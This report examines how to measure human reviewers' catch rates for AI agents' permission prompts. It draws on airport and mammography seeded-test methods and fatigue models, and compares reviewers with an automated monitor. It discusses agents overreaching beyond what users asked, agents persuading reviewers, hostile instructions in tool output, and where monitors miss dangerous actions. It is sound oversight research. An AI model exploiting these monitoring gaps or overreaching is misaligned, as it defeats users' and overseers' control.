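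Writing rules did not help. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved 133 of the 199 cases of overreach that came up. Yan could not establish why they approved more than the other groups. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among those Yan had assigned at random.

Anthropic's experiment left open whether people look more carefully at prompts that a model has picked out, and the group with the model helps to answer that. These participants knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure, and seven of its ten referrals were overreach. They approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% for the people who saw every action. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that referral made them stricter. If the model had blocked everything it referred,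 it would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, along with three of the eleven necessary actions.

Yan's participants blocked 60%, while Anthropic's testers caught 14%. The lack of real stakes can't fully explain this difference, because neither group had anything at stake.

The frequency of bad actions may be a better explanation. Overreach made up 39% of the actions in Yan's study. It first appeared as the third or sixth action, depending on the order, and participants never saw more than five necessary actions in a row. An Anthropic tester might have answered 50 harmless prompts before seeing a dangerous one. When both kinds of error are equally serious, signal-detection theory says a reviewer in Yan's study should stop an action if the evidence is at least 1.6 times as likely for a bad action as for a harmless one. If only one action in 50 is bad, that threshold rises to 49. Yan's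 participants therefore had more reason to refuse and more recent practice at refusing.

A rough calculation suggests that rarity could explain most of the gap. If it lowered the catch rate as much on the z scale as it did in the visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, a catch rate of 60% would fall to about 24%. But nobody has shown that the shift carries over from visual search to permission prompts, and the two permission studies differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap rarity explains.

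Participants also had little time to tire or stop noticing the prompts, because the whole study, including questionnaires, took about 11 minutes. Supervising the assistant was their only job, whereas the testers were trying to get coding done. The prompts described each action in plain language, so participants didn't have to work out what a shell command would do.

Yan may also have made participants more alert to overreach. Before the task, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, five of which described it doing something the user hadn't asked for. The questions closely matched six of the seven cases of overreach. The exception was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people who saw every action approved it. They may have missed it because the questions hadn't prepared them for it, or because a phone call seemed harmless. Excluding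 the call, this group blocked 68% of the overreach.

The two studies differ in what they count as a miss. A user offered travel insurance for $12 may read the prompt, decide the insurance is worth having, and buy it. Yan's scoring counts this as a failure to block overreach, even though the user made a good decision. Approving a clearly dangerous command is much harder to defend. The 60% may therefore understate how attentive Yan's participants were.

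People can miss many unsafe requests even when such requests are common, particularly if the prompt gives them too little information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), half of the requests were unsafe. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) and 91.7% of the harmless ones. With a redesigned prompt, they approved only 24% of the unsafe requests, and most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Even with the conventional prompt, their catch rate of 45% was well above that of Anthropic's testers.

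People are poor judges of how much they catch. Yan's participants reported feeling in control whichever way they gave permission, including the group that let through 60% of the overreach. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents' work ran tests and inspected the results, but never obtained the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though some defects were much harder for them to find than others.

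## How to measure a human baseline

Neither reviewers' confidence nor their approval records show how much they catch, so a deployer has to put known dangerous actions in front of them and count how many they stop. For the actual-reviewer baseline, the procedure would look roughly like this:

1. Decide whose reviews the baseline should describe, and draw the sample from those reviews.
2. Keep the reviewers' normal workload, tools and deadlines.
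3. Plant known dangerous actions at random points in the normal queue, rarely enough that reviewers don't come to expect them.
4. Count how often the same reviewers stop harmless actions.
5. Give the automated reviewer the same actions.
6. Report the catch rate by position in the queue, with confidence intervals.

The right population to sample depends on the decision. A company that wants to stop prompting all its engineers should include the sessions in which people already bypass the prompts. A company changing the rules only for live databases should sample the people who work on them.

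### Planted threats at airports

Airports have run seeded tests for decades. The software in the airport study described earlier uses a technique called *threat image projection*. It adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife, at a random position, to the X-rays of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the picture disappears and the screener inspects the real bag again. Otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.

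European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize staff based on their scores. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the scores justify these uses. The data came from four years of records at one European airport and covered about 1.2 million planted threats and 728 screeners. The study compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray.

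Screeners with better scores did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. Some planted images are unrealistically easy, and in earlier research screeners at an international airport thought about a third looked artificial. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a screener who scores 90% would catch 90% of real threats. The scores are better suited to comparing screeners with each other, or one year with the next.

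Even that requires many planted threats per person. A score's *reliability* is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences and not chance. At this airport, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 planted threats per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Scores with consequences for individuals should reach at least 0.8, which required 159 and 324, respectively. The numbers rose because the average catch rate rose, so screeners differed less. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the pictures, since each library held about 1,000 and the airport replaced as few as 10% a year.

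*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of threat images that represents the items screeners are supposed to find. The same applies to agents, because a company that keeps reusing the same 20 dangerous commands will eventually be measuring whether its engineers remember them. The company should also check that the planted commands are about as hard to spot as real ones. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a planned check of this kind for American airports, which would compare screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on real and fictional threats.

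The airport records lack an important figure, the false-alarm rate. The software counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those rejections were not false alarms, because the bags contained oversized bottles of liquid or laptops that should have been taken out. Companies that use agents can measure the false-alarm rate fairly cheaply by taking a random sample of ordinary prompts, establishing which actions were harmless, and counting how many of those the users refused. If users refused 30 of 1,000 harmless actions, the false-alarm rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 4%.

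### How planting items changes behaviour

People catch a larger share of threats when threats are more common, so planting threats raises the catch rate. Airports want this effect, and because they plant threats all the time, their scores reflect their normal screening. But if a company plants dangerous commands for a month and then stops, the catch rate it measures may be higher than the rate in the following months.

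The mammography experiment by Evans and colleagues is a good model for planting test cases with little effect on how reviewers work. Their 100 planted cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which they considered too small a change to matter. Each radiologist saw only about eight of the cases in nine months, and none reported recognizing one. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report, so those who missed a cancer got no feedback that might have made them more careful.

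The study also sensibly included some mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal, a year or two before another scan revealed the cancer. If a company builds its test only from incidents that somebody noticed at the time, it will leave out the dangers that people find hardest to notice and overstate the catch rate.

Real dangerous commands may be so rare that planting even a few makes dangerous commands much more common. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, planting one in every 1,000 makes dangerous commands 11 times as common. Most experiments on rarity compared rare targets with targets that appeared in half the images, so they don't show how much a change from one low rate to another would matter. A company could find out by planting commands at different rates for randomly chosen groups of users. If the catch rate rises with the planting rate, the lowest rate gives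 the least distorted baseline.

Immediate feedback has another risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in planted images may assume a bag is safe once the screen shows that the suspicious object was not a test. Similarly, a user who refuses a real dangerous command and sees no message that it was a test might approve it when the agent asks again. It seems safer to tell users about the planted commands only after the measurement ends. The program must also be unable to run a planted command, whatever the user clicks. After the user responds, it should show the real prompt that the planted one replaced.

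### Laboratory results can mislead in either direction

Testing people on prepared items in a laboratory is much easier than measuring them at work. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, tested how well laboratory results represent real work. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. In the clinic, they did significantly better and differed less from one another than in the laboratory. A baseline from this laboratory would have understated the radiologists' performance in the clinic.

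In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, by contrast, radiologists missed far more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) also found that ten expert readers did somewhat better under test conditions, when they reread 200 of their own cases. They suggest that Gur's radiologists did better in the clinic partly because they had computer-aided diagnosis only there.

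How Soh and colleagues chose their cases could also explain some of the improvement they found. Each set contained 10 cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and, where enough existed, 10 that the same reader had missed. Readers had therefore originally caught little more than half of these cancers. Some of the misses were probably bad luck, so we would expect the catch rate to rise on a second reading even if the laboratory made no difference.

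Whether a laboratory study overstates or understates the catch rate in real work therefore seems to depend on what the laboratory changes. Making cancers more common raises the catch rate, while taking away tools or information that reviewers normally use lowers it. An agent experiment can do both at once, for example by showing many dangerous commands to people who don't know the project, so no standard correction can turn a laboratory catch rate into an estimate for real work.

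Laboratory tests may not even identify the best reviewers. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, compared 83 radiologists' test scores with their clinical records. Across all the tests, the correlation between catch rates in the two settings was 0.15, which could easily have been due to chance. The correlation was close to zero for tests with 30 cancers among 109 mammograms, but 0.46 for tests with 15 cancers, more of them hard to see. Miglioretti and colleagues point out that obvious cancers don't help separate good readers from poor ones, but they are less sure why having fewer cancers should matter.

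A laboratory is still useful for estimating the ideal-reviewer baseline. Competent people could examine the same planted commands there with plenty of time and all the information they want. The gap between their catch rate and that of working reviewers would show how much working conditions reduce detection, provided that the reviewers in the laboratory don't lose access to anything they need.

### When reviewers disagree about what is good

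These methods assume that somebody knows which items are bad. A March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows that such labels can be unreliable, even for code that a project has already accepted.

METR wanted to know whether AI-written code that passes automated tests would satisfy the people who maintain the software. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but METR didn't tell them which ones, or that the projects had merged them.

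The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. The other 32% can't be treated as simple false alarms, because the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks, and standards may have changed since the original merge. They also judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to acceptable on average. METR concludes that the last stage of deciding whether to accept code is partly subjective.

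METR corrected for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted patches known to be good. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model scores 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests. The models dated from mid-2024 to September 2025, so newer ones may do better.

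The correction relies on assumptions that become clearer when written out. Let g be the share of a model's patches that are truly good, and b the rate at which maintainers accept bad ones. If they accept good AI patches as often as good human ones, then

share accepted = 0.68 × g + b × (1 − g)

Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68 gives g, the share of patches that are good, only if maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept 10% of bad patches (b = 0.10), a model with a 34% acceptance rate has written 41% good patches, not 50%. METR had maintainers review 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the automated tests, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. That suggests b is small for patches that fail the tests, but bad patches that pass them may be harder to recognize.

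The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%, so the model's score of 50% could be anywhere from 43% to 63% before counting uncertainty in the model's acceptance rate. METR's published intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68%.

The same idea would work for permission prompts. If careful experts stop 80% of the planted commands and ordinary users stop 40%, users achieve half of what careful review achieves. Reporting the original figures would also be important, because the ratio alone doesn't show whether the experts missed a fifth of the planted commands or disagreed that they were dangerous.

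#### What counts as risky

Disagreement is likely to be worse for agents' actions, since the same command can be routine in one project and disastrous in another. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three raters sort 125 actions into those that were safe, those that needed approval and those that the system should block. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called *Fleiss' kappa*, was 0.52. Kappa is

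(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. A value of 0.52 is moderate.

The raters, however, were AI personas rather than people. Turan set them up to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, so some of the disagreement was built in. He also chose many of the actions because they were hard to classify. But the personas came from language models, which may share assumptions that real engineers would dispute. We therefore can't infer from the figure how much people disagree, and it could be too low or too high.

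It does show how much a catch rate can depend on who supplies the labels. The cautious persona called 45 of the actions safe, leaving 80 that needed attention, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe, leaving 38. A reviewer who stopped exactly those 38 actions would have a catch rate of 100% by the pragmatic persona's labels but at most 48% by the cautious persona's.

Turan used his own judgement as the reference for scoring automated reviewers, and the majority of the personas matched it only 74% of the time. A company could get a better reference by asking several engineers who know the project to label each action independently. They should see what the user had asked for, but not what any reviewer decided. Users' own approvals, which OpenAI has used as a standard, are a poor standard for measuring whether users approve too much.

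Reporting separate catch rates for the actions on which all the engineers agree and the actions they dispute keeps the difficult cases in the test without assuming that they have clear answers. A test limited to the agreed actions would consist mostly of obvious ones, so it would have the same weakness as a mammography test full of obvious cancers.

### Pairing people with the automated reviewer

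When both reviewers judge the same actions, neither can look better because it had an easier set. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* compared two radiologists with three language models on 377 chest X-rays. Each radiologist read the images in a different random order, without seeing the correct labels or anyone else's answers. Breathing tubes were in the wrong position in only 0.8% of images in the full collection, too few for a useful paired comparison, so the researchers selected a set with many more faulty placements.

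Selecting more bad items for people to review brings back the problem of prevalence. Companies testing an automated reviewer can avoid this by planting dangerous commands at a low rate in people's normal queues and saving the conversation and files as they stood at each one. They can then run the automated reviewer on the saved copies.

Suppose that of 100 planted commands, both reviewers stop 40, only the automated reviewer stops 25, only the person stops 10, and neither stops the other 25. The automated reviewer catches 65% and the person 50%. Because both reviewed the same commands, the 95% interval for the difference depends mainly on the 35 on which they disagreed, and runs from 4 to 26 percentage points. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would give a wider interval, from 1 to 29. Pairing the results also identifies the 10 commands that only the person stopped, which a company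 would want to examine before removing the person.

### Position in the queue and the number of planted items

A single catch rate hides any decline over the day. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million mammogram readings by their position in the batch. They looked at missed cancers, false alarms and correct answers, and adjusted for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists.

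A company can also randomly choose the positions of planted commands before each session starts. Some users will stop early, so the fair comparison is between users assigned an early planted command and users assigned a late one, counting only those in each group who answered enough prompts to reach the late position.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers reported catch rates of about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

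n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.83] / (0.17 − 0.05)² ≈ 103

planted commands, or 206 altogether. (An exact test, which is safer with so few catches, needs about 120 in each group.) With 103 in each, we might see 5 catches late and 18 early. The 95% intervals would be about 2% to 11% and 11% to 26%, so the study could show that the catch rate had fallen but not by how much. Telling 15% from 17% would take more than 5,000 planted commands in each group.

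The cost depends on how rarely the company plants them. For 100 people who each answer 100 prompts a day, collecting 206 planted commands would take:

| Planting rate | Prompts needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20,600 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 206,000 | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,060,000 | 206 |

A two-day test would be convenient, but each person would see about one planted command a day and might start watching for them. Planting one in 1,000 seems a reasonable compromise for a company of this size.

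The calculation assumes that the results are independent. If the early and late groups contain different people, and each person sees ten planted commands, each person's results will be correlated because some people are consistently more careful than others. If that correlation is 0.2, the company would need 2.8 times as many planted commands, or about 290 in each group. Testing many people a few times each is therefore better.

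Scoring individual reviewers is much harder. Airport screeners' scores reached a reliability of 0.7 with about 100 planted items each. At one planted command per 1,000 prompts, someone who answers 100 prompts a day would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to see that many. Fewer would be enough if users of agents differ more than screeners do, but nobody has yet measured this.

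## When the deployer decides how much people must review

The company deploying an agent decides which actions need approval, what each prompt shows and roughly how many prompts a person must answer in a day. Anthropic has observed that the more approvals users see, the less attention they pay to each. The actual-reviewer baseline therefore depends partly on the company's own choices, even if the company measures its reviewers' catch rate correctly.

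Users also affect how much they must review, by running several agents at once or by clicking "don't ask again". But the deployer can change the number of prompts for everyone. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, introduced a sandbox for Claude Code and reported that it cut prompts by 84% in internal use. At that rate, someone who used to answer 200 prompts would answer 32.

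### A reviewer who tires

Turan, whose AI personas disagreed about which actions were risky, also simulated an automated filter that refers some of an agent's actions to a person and lets the rest run. The person stops a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the person has reviewed so far, and C is their capacity, the number they can review before they start to tire. The slope is the reliability they lose with each further action, and r_min is the lowest their reliability can fall.

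Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the person stops every dangerous action among the first 25, half of those around the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. If dangerous actions are equally likely at every position, the average catch rate over 100 reviews is (25 + 23.6 + 7)/100, or about 56%. The three terms cover the first 25 reviews, the next 40 and the last 35.

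| Actions reviewed | Average catch rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 100% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 200 | 38% |

In this model, cutting the prompts from 200 to 32 would raise the person's catch rate from 38% to 98%, if the dangerous actions still produced prompts. An automated reviewer that catches 80% would look much better than the person before the cut and clearly worse after it, even though the automated reviewer and the person's training had not changed.

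### Why reviewing less can stop more

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and the filter refers the ones it scores as riskiest. The first 25 referrals include 10 of the dangerous actions, and the first 50 include 15.

| Actions referred | Dangerous actions among them | Stopped by the person | Let through in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
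| 100 | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 20 | 7.6 | 12.4 |

The fewest dangerous actions get through with 50 referrals. With 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes but never sees half of the dangerous actions, and with 200, the reviewer sees them all but is too tired to stop most of them.

This result depends on the filter as well as on fatigue. If the filter picked actions at random, 50 referrals would include only 5 dangerous ones and the person would stop about 4, fewer than the 7.6 they would stop by reviewing everything. With referrals in random order, one more referral increases the number of dangerous actions stopped only if, approximately,

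q/a > 1 − r/A

where q is the probability that the extra action is dangerous, a is the share of dangerous actions among those already referred, r is the person's current reliability and A is their average reliability so far. After 100 referrals, r is 20% and A is 56%, so the extra action must be at least 64% as likely to be dangerous as the average action already referred. A filter that can't tell actions apart always meets this condition, so a deployer with a useless filter should refer everything.

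Turan ran the simulation on his 125 labelled actions, with a language model scoring their risk. He counted any action that needed approval or blocking as dangerous.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when referring everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

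The best policy depends on how reliable the reviewer is assumed to be. Turan scored the filter as though the reviewer never made a mistake, and penalized letting through an action of the worst kind 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. Under those assumptions, the best policy was to refer almost everything to the reviewer. A deployer who assumes an ideal reviewer could therefore give actual reviewers more than they can review well.

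The exact percentages will not carry over to ordinary use, because 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous. Turan also assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to human data, and he says his result follows from this assumption. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assumed a different curve for people who classify images. Their simulated reviewers improve briefly as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve, and start fresh in the next session. In the three examples they plot, accuracy falls towards 50%, 60% or 70%. If the accuracy of people who review agents' actions levels off that high, overloading them does less damage than in Turan's simulation. Neither curve includes recovery within a session, so we can't use them to estimate the effect of a short break.

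### If reviewers start at 17%

Turan acknowledges that his fresh reviewer, who misses nothing, is unrealistically good. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later on. Even their early rate was lower than that of Turan's reviewer when exhausted.

Suppose instead that a person catches 17% of dangerous actions for the first 25 prompts, and that the catch rate then falls steadily to 5% by the 50th prompt and stays there. The average catch rate is then 14% over 50 prompts, 9% over 100 and 7% over 200. In the example with 20 dangerous actions, 17.9 get through with 50 prompts and 18.6 with 200. Choosing the best number of prompts now stops less than one more dangerous action out of 20. Even if a perfect filter put all 20 among the first 25 prompts, the person would still approve about 17 of them.

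Cutting the number of prompts therefore does little on its own if reviewers miss most dangers even when they are fresh. The deployer also has to raise the share of dangers they catch at the start of the session.

However, the 17% may depend on the deployer's choices. Each tester saw only one dangerous command in a session, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. A filter that removes harmless prompts makes the remaining ones more likely to be dangerous, which could make people more willing to refuse them. Turan's formula omits this effect because it assumes reliability depends only on how many actions the person has reviewed.

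The closest test of that hope, Yan's experiment, was discouraging. Participants were no stricter when a model cut their prompts from 18 to 10, even though overreach made up 70% of the remaining prompts. The result is weaker evidence about someone who answers 200 prompts a day, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone and overreach was already common among the original 18.

### What a deployer can change

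The best-practicable baseline is human review after the deployer has made the improvements it can reasonably make. The deployer can ask about fewer actions, have people review plans, show what an action would do, and arrange breaks or rotate reviewers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend giving reviewers breaks, rotating them, reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement, planting errors for reviewers to catch, grouping related actions into one review, and ending productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They argue that no single measure is enough. Their list draws mainly on research into other kinds of automation, so it is a better guide to what to try than to how much each change would help.

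#### Fewer decisions

A rule reduces the number of decisions people must make only if it allows or blocks an action without asking them. In Yan's experiment, a rule that the assistant must never read private data would have blocked both cases of overreach involving such data without blocking anything necessary. But 23 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask", and they then approved 32 of the 46 requests to read their bank transactions or private messages. A deployer could make "never" the default for actions that tasks rarely need, and let users make exceptions.

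Deployers could also stop asking about actions that are easy to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. Yan suggests letting reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. Neither proposal has a measured catch rate, and a countdown would bring back the problem of a signal that disappears while the user is looking elsewhere.

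#### Reviewing plans

People push back on plans far more often than on permission prompts, so plans may be a good place to direct their attention. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help participants as much with stopping a problematic action once it was visible.

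Plan review may therefore prevent dangerous actions without making people better at catching them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which describes how developers supervise coding agents, explains that drafting a plan with the agent could prevent such actions by settling what the task requires and making the agent less likely to misunderstand it.

A catch rate for permission prompts would not show this benefit. Suppose an agent would propose 10 dangerous actions without planning, planning prevents 6 of them, and a person catches half of the dangerous actions the agent does propose. The catch rate is 50% with or without planning, but 5 dangerous actions get through without it and only 2 with it.

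Reviewing a plan can't replace all later review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a particular step. A plan to "remove old test data" may be sensible even if the command that carries it out names the wrong folder. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as an accurate guide to what the agent will do.

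#### Showing the consequences

An action can look harmless when the danger lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, from November 2026, describes a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only this step doesn't reveal the problem.

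The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, which produced 960 decisions. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps in chronological order. The fourth, the consequence screen, contained the same facts as the log but connected them in a statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. People still had to decide whether this broke the instructions.

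| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The benefit of organizing the information is less certain than the benefit of providing it. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

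People with more information also refused more harmless requests, so their higher catch rate could partly reflect a greater readiness to refuse. The pooled figures give a d′ of about 1.3 for the short description and 1.8 for the consequence screen. If people using the consequence screen had refused harmless requests only as often as those with the short description, the signal-detection formulas imply they would have caught about 65% of the unsafe ones instead of 76%, still well above the 45% caught with the short description.

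The consequence screen did not help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the screen. The statements in the experiment were also always correct. In practice, a monitoring program has to derive them, and in a separate test that program recognized 107 of 120 violations. Nobody has yet tested whether people notice when a statement is wrong or incomplete.

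A clearer display can make people more confident in their mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but the researchers saw no meaningful improvement in accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than with the old display, by 0.85 standard deviations. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but deployers should measure how many errors people catch, as well as how quickly they work or how much they like the screen.

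#### Feedback, breaks and rotation

Showing people their mistakes may raise the catch rate more than a new display does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced defects the visible checks did not detect. The programmers fixed 10 of 36 such defects in the first round. After the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second. Every programmer received this feedback, so practice could explain some of the gain.

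Reviewers' alertness after a failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but if the effect is real, an occasional planted error won't keep reviewers alert for long.

The case for scheduled breaks is weak. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) note that the European 20-minute limit for airport screeners has no clear empirical basis. In their simulation, breaks reduced screeners' distress without changing their performance. Breaks may be worth having just to reduce distress, although a user whose prompts are spread over the day already has plenty of time between them.

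A reviewer who rotates in may not know what the user asked the agent to do. Airports don't have this problem, because a new screener can judge a bag as well as the old one. Rotation makes more sense for a team that reviews other people's agents full time, especially if each prompt includes the original instructions.

### Too costly, or still too weak?

A deployer might reply that the redesigned review is too burdensome. The consequence screen took about twice as long per decision as the short description, and users may dislike being slowed down. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Some of the users whose incident reports Zhong and colleagues studied had turned off all prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session, and the redesigned review would catch nothing if users bypassed it too.

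But better prompts can take less time overall if there are fewer of them. At the median times in the consequence-screen experiment, 200 short prompts take 54 minutes and 50 consequence screens take 28. Checking at better moments can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people finished tasks 13.5% faster when they confirmed the agent's work at intermediate points, and 81% preferred this. The saving probably depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, because an early check is most useful when it prevents wasted work.

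The objection that redesigned review is still too weak is harder to answer. People with the best screen approved 24% of unsafe requests, even though half of all requests were unsafe and nobody had time to develop a habit of approving them. They would probably miss more in ordinary work, where dangerous actions are rare. The monitoring program behind the screen may also work better without human reviewers. When the program could block actions directly, the number of test runs in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. People judged different cases, so these figures don't show that the program beats a person, but they suggest that a person should review mainly the cases in which the program lacks evidence or the user has information the program doesn't have.

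A randomized trial inside a company could settle much of this. One group of users would keep the current prompts, another would get the redesigned review, and a third would get the automated reviewer. The company would plant rare dangerous actions among the agent's proposals before any filter or rule applied, so that an action a filter let through without a prompt would count as a miss. Distinguishing a catch rate of 76% from one of 89% would take about 130 planted actions in each group, or more if each person saw several.

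Planted actions can't show what plan review prevents, so the company would also have to count the dangerous actions that agents propose on their own and any harm that follows. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring what people detect, how much time and mental effort oversight takes, and how well people recover from errors. The trial should last for months, because some of a new screen's benefit may come from its novelty. Randomly varying the number of prompts within the redesigned group would also produce the measured fatigue curve that Turan calls for.

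If the redesigned review catches about as much as the automated reviewer and the company can afford it, poor results from today's prompts are not a good reason to remove people. If people still miss most of the planted actions when they see only ten prompts a day, each with its consequences clearly stated, the company can't blame the misses on the number of prompts or the way it presents them.

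## How the choice of baseline changes a deployment claim

In March 2026, Anthropic called its automated reviewer "arguably a regression" from careful approval. In August, it made the reviewer the default on the grounds that it did at least as well as an average user. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic compared the tool with a careful reviewer in March and with an average user in August. The tool and the evidence had also changed by then, but the change of baseline alone was enough to reverse the conclusion.

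### What changed between March and August

The automated reviewer makes up to two passes over each action it checks. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it makes a second pass, reasoning step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured both configurations in March.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
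| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass raises the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) from about 2.9 to 3.6 and its threshold for blocking an action (c) from about −0.1 to 0.8. Out of 200 harmless actions, the first pass alone would block about 17, and the two passes together would block about one. The 17% miss rate therefore partly reflects how few interruptions Anthropic wanted. A team protecting a live database might prefer the first pass alone, which a careful person would find harder to beat.

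The reviewer model receives what the user typed and the command the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the reviewer to approve a command, and it removes the results because they may contain hostile instructions. Without them, the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found the job in a list or made up the name, whereas a careful person could scroll up and check.

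Anthropic improved the tool between March and August. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed Claude Sonnet 5 as the default reviewing model, in place of the Sonnet 4.6 used in March.

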